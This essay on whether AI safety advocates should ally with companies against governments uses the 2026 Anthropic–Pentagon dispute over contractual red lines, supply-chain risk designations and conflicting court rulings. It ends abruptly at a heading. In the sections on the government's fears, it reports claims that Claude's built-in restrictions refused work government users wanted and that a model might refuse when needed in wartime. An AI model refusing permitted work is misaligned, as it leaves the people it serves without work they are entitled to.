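# When Safety Advocates Should Ally with AI Companies Against Governments

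## The choice, and the 2026 dispute that made it pressing

AI safety advocates are the non-profit groups, researchers and campaigners, including civil liberties organisations when they act on AI, who press companies and governments to build and use artificial intelligence safely. They have mostly wanted governments to restrain the companies. But sometimes a government demands something of a company that both the company and the advocates oppose, and the advocates have to decide whether to help a firm they would otherwise criticise. Many faced that decision in 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, fell out with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

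The company in such a dispute is usually one of the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The state actor may be a ministry, a military, a regulator, a prosecutor, an intelligence agency, or a state, provincial or foreign government. The term is this broad because public bodies want different things. An advocate could sensibly support a regulator that orders a company to publish its test results and oppose a military that orders the same company to drop a restriction. In the Anthropic dispute, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acted against the company, about a dozen civilian agencies followed the president's instruction, and two federal courts later reached opposite results.

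### Four options

Advocates can back the company, back the government, back neither, or stay out.

An advocate backs the company through any public act that helps its side, such as a separate statement, a joint campaign, or an amicus brief (a written argument to the court from someone outside the lawsuit). Every such act counts as an alliance, even if the advocate and the company never speak to each other. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology took this option by filing a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

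Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute backed the government. After a court ruled for Anthropic in August, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objected that the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. The institute is a general policy group rather than an AI safety organisation, but a safety advocate could consistently hold the same view.

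Backing neither side means taking a public position on the question while rejecting both parties' answers. An advocate might argue, for instance, that Congress should decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance, and that neither a supplier's terms of service nor a defence secretary's memorandum is a proper substitute. An advocate who does this has to form a view and will probably annoy both parties. Staying out means making no public statement and spending the time on something else. It avoids those difficulties, but the judges and the press will hear only from other people.

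### Why the choice is hard

The discomfort is greatest for people who have spent years asking for more government control of AI. They argue that private firms should not decide alone how such powerful systems operate, and that a company's voluntary policy is no substitute for law. Hegseth used much the same language against Anthropic when he wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the destiny of the armed forces. An advocate who has complained about unelected tech executives can't dismiss that argument because this time the executives were defending a limit the advocate supports.

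But "government control" can mean either that the state limits what companies build and sell, which is what most safety advocates have asked for, or that it commands what a company's systems will do for the state. In this dispute the department wanted Anthropic to remove a safety restriction. The advocates' general preference for public authority over private discretion favored the department, but their view of this particular restriction favored Anthropic.

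The company's own politics make the choice harder still. The news site The Information published what it described as a memo that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sent to his staff on 27 February. It attributed the government's hostility to the company's failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up its red lines. That explanation suited Amodei, and his word doesn't settle the government's motives. If he was right, advocates who stayed out were watching a firm be punished for the position they want firms to take. If he was wrong, advocates who rallied to Anthropic were helping a large supplier resist an ordinary demand from a customer, with billions of dollars of its revenue at stake.

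### The contract and the red lines, 2024 to February 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the military had Claude Gov, Anthropic's dedicated models for national security users. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). After 18 months of vetting, the defence department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration, a civilian agency, announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

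Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions are the red lines of the dispute. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

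In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy with a memorandum instructing officials to write "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services.

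Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language from 4 December until 4 March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. Pentagon officials denied that the fight was about weapons or surveillance, as Allyn (2026) reported in *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, and said that a private company cannot dictate how the government uses technology in war. Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line.

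### Ultimatum, refusal and designation, 24 February to 4 March

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

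Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the request simple and common-sense and said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

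At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon.

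The formal designation is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. In a four-page memorandum giving the reasons, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations, that it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and that it had grown hostile in the press while talks continued. Talks were still under way on the morning of 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him that the two sides were "very close".

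More than a hundred business customers soon contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them. The company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars.

### Two statutes and two lawsuits

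Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so there are two cases, and each side can truthfully say it has won.

One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a 2010 effort in Congress to protect military information systems as their supply chains became global. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems where an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March (Beck 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Its five-count complaint in the federal district court in San Francisco also attacked the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. It asked the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to review the § 4713 designation, the subject of its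 *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
| Also at issue | President's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Nothing beyond the designation |
| Interim decision | 26 March: judge blocks the measures | 8 April: court refuses to pause the designation |
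| Main ruling | 27 August: against the government | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
| Further review | Government appealed the March injunction on 2 April; both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit | Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October |

The interim decisions left Anthropic partly excluded. The March injunction returned matters to where they stood before 27 February, but it did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's April order left the other designation in force. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained that contractors could not use Anthropic's products in department work on the systems the law covers, but could otherwise do business with the company. Government lawyers had by then backed away in court from Hegseth's statement about "any commercial activity". In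 May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic could sign no new defence contracts but could keep its contracts with other agencies.

Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout the dispute. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a project to apply its new Mythos model to defensive cybersecurity, and it had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss collaboration. According to news reports from about the same time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Mythos. An advocate who joins a dispute like this should expect that the company and the government may do business with each other before it ends.

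On 27 August Judge Lin ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government under § 4713. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that two of the three judges held that Hegseth had acted reasonably and had not retaliated. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations. The appeals court upheld the exclusion from defence work under the 2018 law, while Lin struck down the designation under § 3252 and the wider bans.

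On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). It argued that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. No report of a decision had appeared by early December, so advocates choosing a side then had to do so while the law was unsettled.

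### What an alliance can cost, and the order of the decision

An advocate who allies with a company can lose three things. The first is freedom from dependence on anything the company can withdraw, such as money, access, data or jobs. The second is legitimacy, the standing to speak for the public, which suffers once officials and readers see the advocate as the firm's helper. The third is independent critique, the ability and willingness to criticise the company in public and be believed. These losses are real even when the company is right, but an advocate who considers them first may let embarrassment about the company decide a question about the government's conduct. It is better to start with the government's act, since there is little reason to defend the company against an act that is lawful and sensible. Next the advocate asks who should hold the disputed power, which may be neither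 party, and then whether the company is likely to keep to its position once doing so hurts its interests. Only then can the advocate judge whether the alliance is worth the loss of independence. If it is, the advocate still has to choose a form of support and an argument, and settle in advance the terms on which to leave.

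## Judge what the government is doing

The same government conduct can be fair in one role and abusive in another, so an advocate first needs to know which role the government is playing. As a buyer, it chooses what to pay for and may decline to buy if it dislikes the seller's terms. As a regulator, it sets rules for a whole class of firms, normally in advance and under a statute. As an investigator, it examines whether one firm broke an existing rule and has to prove the breach to a court. As a commander in an emergency, it orders a firm to supply something against its will. As a punisher, it makes a firm worse off for what the firm has done, which is proper after a proven breach but not when officials use a power that Congress granted for another purpose.

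Hegseth and Trump took on three of these roles in four days. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth was a buyer asking for different terms, and he also threatened to become a commander by invoking the Defense Production Act. By the evening of 27 February, he and Trump were punishing Anthropic for its refusal with measures that reached far beyond the Defense Department's own purchases.

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated that last change of role as legally significant. American courts let the government restrict the speech of its employees and contractors more than the speech of the public, weighing the competing interests under the test from the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Pickering v. Board of Education*. Lin held that the test did not apply. Ending a contract is an exercise of contractual power, but she found that the government was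 exercising sovereign power, where it has less latitude, when it permanently barred Anthropic from every federal agency, banned private companies' dealings with it, and made a public example of it to deter other firms. She added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* too.

An advocate should therefore judge each act separately, since a bad act on Friday does not make Tuesday's demand unreasonable. Five questions suit any of them, whoever the state actor is:

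1. Does the law allow the act?
2. Did the government follow a fair process?
3. Does the stated reason fit the measure?
4. Does the measure fall on all firms alike?
5. Would the advocate object if the target were a firm the advocate dislikes?

A government can act lawfully and still act badly, so finding its actions legal does not settle whether they are right. An advocate can judge those actions without deciding whether a supplier should be able to limit military use at all.

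### What the law allowed

The ban on commercial dealings is the easiest of the 2026 measures to judge. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported it and did not defend it, although they had earlier refused to agree to an order blocking it. The two supply-chain risk designations are harder to judge because they rest on laws that define such a risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
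|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" |
| With what result | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" a system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Who reviews it | District courts, under general administrative law | The D.C. Circuit only |

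Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert sabotage. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, in a contract, and she found no articulable basis for suspecting that it would secretly interfere. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. She reasoned that the limits Congress put on the power would mean nothing if a secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant or hard to trust.

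Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, interpreted a more loosely worded law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), he held that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone will manipulate a product to deny its function. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that no bad motive is necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He said the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the two courts do not contradict each other on the meaning of the statutes. Lin could not have ruled on the § 4713 designation, because Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit the power to review it.

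Judge Henderson, dissenting, also read the 2018 law narrowly. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from neighbouring words such as "sabotage", and that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She thought the majority's view implied that any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable would be certain, not just likely, to manipulate the product, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

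The wording gives the majority some support. Congress passed the newer law eight years after the older one and used "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted broader coverage. But most software suppliers build limits into their products, and a reading that covers all of them fits poorly with a statute about supply-chain security. Henderson's reading avoids that result. Until the full court acts on Anthropic's petition, though, an advocate can call the § 3252 designation and the ban on dealings unlawful but can't say the same of the § 4713 exclusion.

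### Notice and the risk assessment

Before using § 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Lin found only boilerplate about alternatives in the record. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed no alternatives. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome on X. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the decision only after it sued.

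Section 4713 entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before exclusion, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The department claimed urgency. The D.C. Circuit majority held that any mistake about urgency was harmless, because the department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. Lin had found no urgency that justified acting first. She relied on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about a firm the government had labelled a "Chinese military company", for the rule that officials must normally disclose the unclassified basis for such a label before applying it.

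Advocates do not have to settle which court applied that rule correctly. Hegseth ended his 27 February post with "This decision is final", so appealing to him afterward is a poor substitute for a hearing beforehand.

### Whether the fear fitted the measures

Katsas gave three grounds for the department's fear in his opinion, which is in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's file on the case. First, Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks. Second, those restrictions had more than once stopped work that government users wanted done. Third, a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed. Media reports in the court record connected that dispute to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.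 Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber", and that the company shapes every new version in training.

Lin examined much of the same history and found it unpersuasive. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The dispute over the operation consisted of one executive's question to a contractor. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Once the department installs a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before use, and the department decides when to install it. Lin also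 noticed that the government's concern had changed. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in updates.

The courts were partly considering different stages. Jones Walker, a law firm, pointed out that the D.C. Circuit had asked the parties in April whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Lin relied on the fact that Anthropic cannot affect them after delivery. For Katsas, it was enough that Anthropic trains the models and so can affect them before delivery. He did not need to believe that anyone at Anthropic planned sabotage, because a model trained to refuse some requests may refuse one that matters in wartime.

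The department had a reasonable worry, but it applies to every company that sells a large language model. Justice Department lawyers told Lin in July that such models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the argument in May, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other such model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic in particular.

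Distrust is a good enough reason for a buyer to leave, and Anthropic had offered to help the department do so. It is also a fair reason to keep a supplier's product out of sensitive systems that contractors run, though Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could have done this without the label. But distrust does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should have had to stop buying software from Anthropic. It is a weaker justification for broader measures, and the officials who were discussing Mythos with Anthropic in April were not acting as if they feared the company.

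### Refusal or criticism

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin ruled for Anthropic without a trial because she found that no reasonable factfinder could decide otherwise. The government punished the company the day after Amodei's public statement. Hegseth's post accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen. The government argued that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly, and that Amodei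 had campaigned on AI safety for years without penalty. Lin answered that the department had also tolerated the red lines for two years while clearing Anthropic for classified work, and that nobody there had raised a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. She did not rule on the company's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination.

The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that advocacy on AI safety is protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Katsas attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the department considered essential. The courts disagreed partly because their cases differed in scope. Lin weighed the president's post, Hegseth's post and the designation together, whereas the D.C. Circuit had only the designation before it. The judges also had different speech in mind. Katsas contrasted the refusal with the company's support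 for regulation, while Lin was concerned with its public criticism of the department. The difference between the statutes cannot account for the disagreement, because both designations came from the same determination of 3 March.

Lin has the stronger case on the evidence, mainly because Michael's memorandum complains about the press, which an official concerned only with the contract term had no need to do. Still, Amodei refused the term and criticised the demand in the same statement, and a judge who defers to the military on security can reasonably give the refusal more weight. Advocates have an interest in this question apart from the red lines, because they learn much of what they know from people inside AI companies who say publicly what their systems cannot safely do. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's measures would chill that kind of debate.

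### One firm, or any firm that refuses

Hegseth's January memorandum was clearly even-handed, since it applied to every AI supplier. An advocate can think it was bad policy without thinking it was unfair to Anthropic.

The designations applied only to Anthropic. The department's best defence is that Anthropic alone had refused, and so had broken a rule that applied to every firm. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, disputed this, saying that the government had since accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. Henderson's objection is stronger because it holds even if the department is consistent. She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's presumed replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's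 demands and risking the label. The department could then threaten every firm, even if it treated them all alike.

The last test changes both the firm and the restriction. Suppose a later administration demands that suppliers of targeting software require a human to approve each strike. A company with a poor safety record refuses and complains to the newspapers. The defence secretary labels it a supply-chain risk, tells contractors not to deal with it, and mocks its chief executive on social media. An advocate who would enjoy this doesn't object to how the government treated Anthropic and merely likes Anthropic's red lines. Advocates can attack that treatment on principle if they would oppose it here too, and they should expect to defend a company like this one day.

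### The states' suits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

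These officials are acting as investigators who have taken their case to court. Every state has a law against deceiving consumers that its attorney general can enforce, so alleging that a company misdescribed its product is routine for these offices. OpenAI can read the claims, contest the evidence and appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, was still finding out why the government considered it dangerous when its customers were already looking for other suppliers. So far, the legal action against OpenAI also fits the reason given for it. That could change if a state asked for a remedy unrelated to safety, such as a say in how ChatGPT describes the governor.

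It is less certain that the states are being even-handed. Children use other companies' chatbots too, and OpenAI says it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. That proposal is sensible, but also convenient for a defendant. Prosecutors have to start with some company, and choosing one that already faces more than a dozen private suits is unsurprising. Suspicion would be justified if the same offices ignored similar evidence against OpenAI's rivals. An advocate who defended Anthropic in March should be ready to say that the states could sue Anthropic on the same kind of evidence.

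An advocate has no reason here to help OpenAI. Since these are still allegations, the advocate can either support the states or wait to see what they can prove.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote on Twitter that every person who had been "in favor of government control of AI" was now against it. Wiblin, who had spent years calling for more public oversight of the most advanced AI, quoted him and took the charge personally. He answered that Andreessen was reducing a complicated question to a single scale from less government control to more. People who want oversight also care what officials do with it. He gave the example of a city that lets its fire chief close streets for public safety. If the chief starts closing them at random and demanding bribes to let people through, someone who supported the power can consistently oppose that use of it.

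Wiblin also said that a government that sincerely feared AI companies would act on the whole industry, guard against China stealing designs, propose legislation and try to keep researchers on its side. Instead, he said, it had punished one company over contract terms. He was speaking on 25 March, before either court had issued its main ruling. The D.C. Circuit has since agreed with him that the refused contract term led to the exclusion, but it ruled that the exclusion was a lawful response to a security risk, while he saw it as a punishment. His point about consistency does not depend on who was right about Anthropic.

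The reply is weaker in Wiblin's other example, about someone who believes that cities should decide on zoning but lives under a mayor who blocks all new housing. Wiblin says that this person may weigh the bad outcome against the good process. That is true, but people disagree about housing, whereas everyone objects to a fire chief who takes bribes. Someone who may set aside a fair process whenever its result is bad enough can justify siding with a favoured party nearly every time. Trump and Hegseth gave advocates both kinds of complaint. The ban on commercial dealings resembles the bribes, since not even the government's lawyers defended it. The demand for all lawful uses resembles the zoning dispute, because an advocate can prefer Anthropic's terms but cannot point to an abuse.

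Case-by-case judgement becomes favouritism when it stops depending on the facts of the case. One sign is that an advocate's conclusions never go against the company they like. The five questions would have gone against Anthropic if the Defense Department had simply let the contract lapse, because advocates would have had no abuse to protest, however much they regretted losing the red lines. Wiblin says most people agree that ending the contract would have been fine. An advocate who would have called that an outrage too was defending Anthropic rather than a principle. Another sign is that an advocate adopts a standard only after learning who the target is. Advocates can easily guard against this by publishing the questions before the next dispute and revising a claim when a court rejects it. Anyone who said in March that both designations were plainly illegal now owes readers a correction,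 or an argument against Katsas that would work equally well for a company they distrust.

Advocates may still support a company because they like the outcome, as long as they say so. "We want these two limits to survive" is honest, and it calls for a different reply than "the government broke the law".

Andreessen's complaint does fit people who asked for "government control" and never specified what kind. The § 4713 ruling should worry them most. Two judges read a supply-chain security law to cover a supplier that restricted its product openly and for reasons the judges called noble. If Congress creates a loosely worded power to block dangerous models, a future official could stretch it just as far. Advocates who want such a power should ask Congress to define the danger narrowly and to require notice before anyone uses it.

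## Ask who should hold the power at stake

An advocate can conclude that the government treated Anthropic unfairly and still have no view on whether a supplier should be able to limit how the military uses its product. The advocate needs such a view, because an alliance shifts power between the company and the government. If outside support had helped Anthropic keep its two red lines, a company would have had a say over military surveillance that the department wanted for itself. Support for the department would have given it more control over that decision.

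The public debate lumped several powers together as "control of AI". One is the power to set policy, such as whether the military may carry out mass surveillance at all. Another is the power to refuse to sell. A third belongs to whoever trains the models, who knows what they can do and can hold back a dangerous one. An advocate could want Congress to set the policy, companies to stay free to refuse sales, and public bodies to have some control over dangerous models.

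### Luckey's case for elected leaders

Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, made a much-discussed argument for the department. Wiblin, who rejects it, calls it the strongest version of the charge that Anthropic acted undemocratically. In steps, it runs:

1. In a democracy, voters choose leaders, and those leaders decide how the country uses force.
2. No limit on use applies itself. Even a ban on targeting innocent civilians leaves someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting.
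3. A supplier that can enforce a limit therefore helps to make those decisions.
4. Voters did not choose the supplier and cannot remove it.
5. So a defence company should not impose limits that go beyond the law and the decisions of elected leaders.

Palmer Luckey says he lets the government decide whom Anduril may sell to. He called it dangerous for Silicon Valley executives to have more power over foreign policy than the president, and said that anyone who disagrees wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). His cautionary example is Google, which left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested.

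Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon, and according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he would have reacted even more strongly than Hegseth did. But people who opposed the punishment accept much of his argument. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, called the department's principle "entirely defensible", since Raytheon does not tell the Pentagon which targets to hit. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made the same point about Lockheed Martin and the F-35 fighter. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), he also called the government's threats against Anthropic disproportionate.

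Few people dispute that elected leaders should decide how the country uses force. Luckey is also right about interpretation. If Michael described the December meeting accurately, Anthropic's leaders expected an officer to call them before the military made an exception to a red line. A company executive would then be deciding, during an operation, what counts as an autonomous weapon.

The argument is weaker where it treats a limit on one product as a share in making policy. A contract that restricts how the military uses Claude does not let Anthropic veto a policy, because the military can buy another model. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, observed that the leading models perform about equally well, and that users prefer the best one to the tenth best only about six times in ten. The Pentagon had also deployed dozens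 of open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

But Luckey would be right about a company whose model no rival could match. In February, Anthropic was closer to that position than the market as a whole suggests, because it had been the first leading AI company on the military's classified networks. Advocates who defend a supplier's right to set limits should say whether they would still defend that right for a monopoly.

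### The freedom to refuse

Wiblin's main reply is that "believe in democracy" has two meanings here. Democracy requires that voters choose leaders and those leaders decide on national security, but it does not require anyone to supply labour or products for whatever purpose the government names, on the government's terms, "on pain of destruction". He points out that China and North Korea are where the state claims that right. He adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits because they would restrain a less scrupulous successor.

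Anthropic claimed only the freedom to refuse, and Amodei wrote that choosing contractors was the department's "prerogative". The threat to use the Defense Production Act was a direct attack on that freedom. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the threat as an attempt to effectively nationalise the company. In *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation*, he also noted that the department was calling Claude both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

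Another reply uses Luckey's own standard. He asked companies to stay within what "legislators and elected leaders" decide, and Michael, according to Lawfare, objected to a company dictating policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". But Rozenshtein found that Congress had passed only some reporting requirements and no substantive rules about which AI applications the military may pursue. The "any lawful use" standard came from Hegseth's January memorandum, and no legislator voted on it. The department was defending an executive preference on a question Congress had not considered, so its democratic claim was weaker than Luckey suggested.

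Still, the freedom to refuse only protects Anthropic from having to supply the military. It doesn't make the company's terms good policy or entitle the company to the contract. Rozenshtein imagines a different government in 2029, with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, refusing to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks the president should be able to walk away from the contract, and most people who supported Anthropic would presumably agree.

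### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, based his argument on power rather than legitimacy in an essay quoted by Gruber (2026). He holds that international law ultimately depends on power, and that a few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, change what a state is free to do. Amodei has compared AI to nuclear weapons, and if the comparison is right, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military. Thompson thought either Anthropic would accept a "subservient position" and let Congress and the president decide how its AI is used, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

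Some readers took this as an endorsement of force. Thompson told the talk show TBPN that he had been describing what would happen, not what should, and regretted not saying so in the essay. He thought the supply-chain designation was probably too broad. He also agreed with Anthropic about surveillance, because the old laws assumed that someone had to physically tap a telephone line, and they did not change when computers removed that obstacle. He wanted the company to sell to the government and Congress to pass a new surveillance law. He said that if legality is not the standard, "someone has to decide", and here that would be a private executive.

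In the same interview he explained why AI raises the problem in a new form. The American government built nuclear weapons itself, but AI costs so much that companies can recover the expense only by selling to everyone. The state is therefore a minor customer for a technology it may come to see as a source of power.

Wiblin answers that an act can be predictable and still wrong. He is right, and Thompson says much the same about his own essay. The essay has done moderately well as a forecast. In June the government forced Anthropic to disable its newest models, and Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that the conflict did not surprise him. But by December neither of the outcomes he described had occurred. Anthropic had not accepted the department's terms, and it was still in business and working with parts of the government.

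Thompson gives advocates a reason to doubt that a company's refusal can protect the public for long. Officials will press harder as AI matters more to them, and a state has more ways to apply pressure than a company has to resist it.

### Did safety arguments arm the Pentagon?

Some critics think the safety movement brought this on itself. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from India's Takshashila Institution, argues that Anthropic and other leading developers spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and asking for controls on its spread. The government could then accept that AI is too dangerous to leave alone but reject the idea that a few private firms should be its guardians. The paper adds that the comparison was always partly self-serving, since controls on spread would also keep out competitors.

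The charge overstates what happened in 2026. The complaints in Michael's memorandum would make sense about ordinary software, and the nuclear comparison came from Thompson.

The criticism is strong as a warning about later disputes. An advocate who compares AI to nuclear weapons gives any government a good reason to take charge of AI, because hardly anyone wants a private company to own nuclear weapons. Advocates who make the comparison should therefore say which public body they would trust with AI and what would limit that body's power. If they would not trust any existing body, they should say so when they make the comparison.

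### What the public prefers

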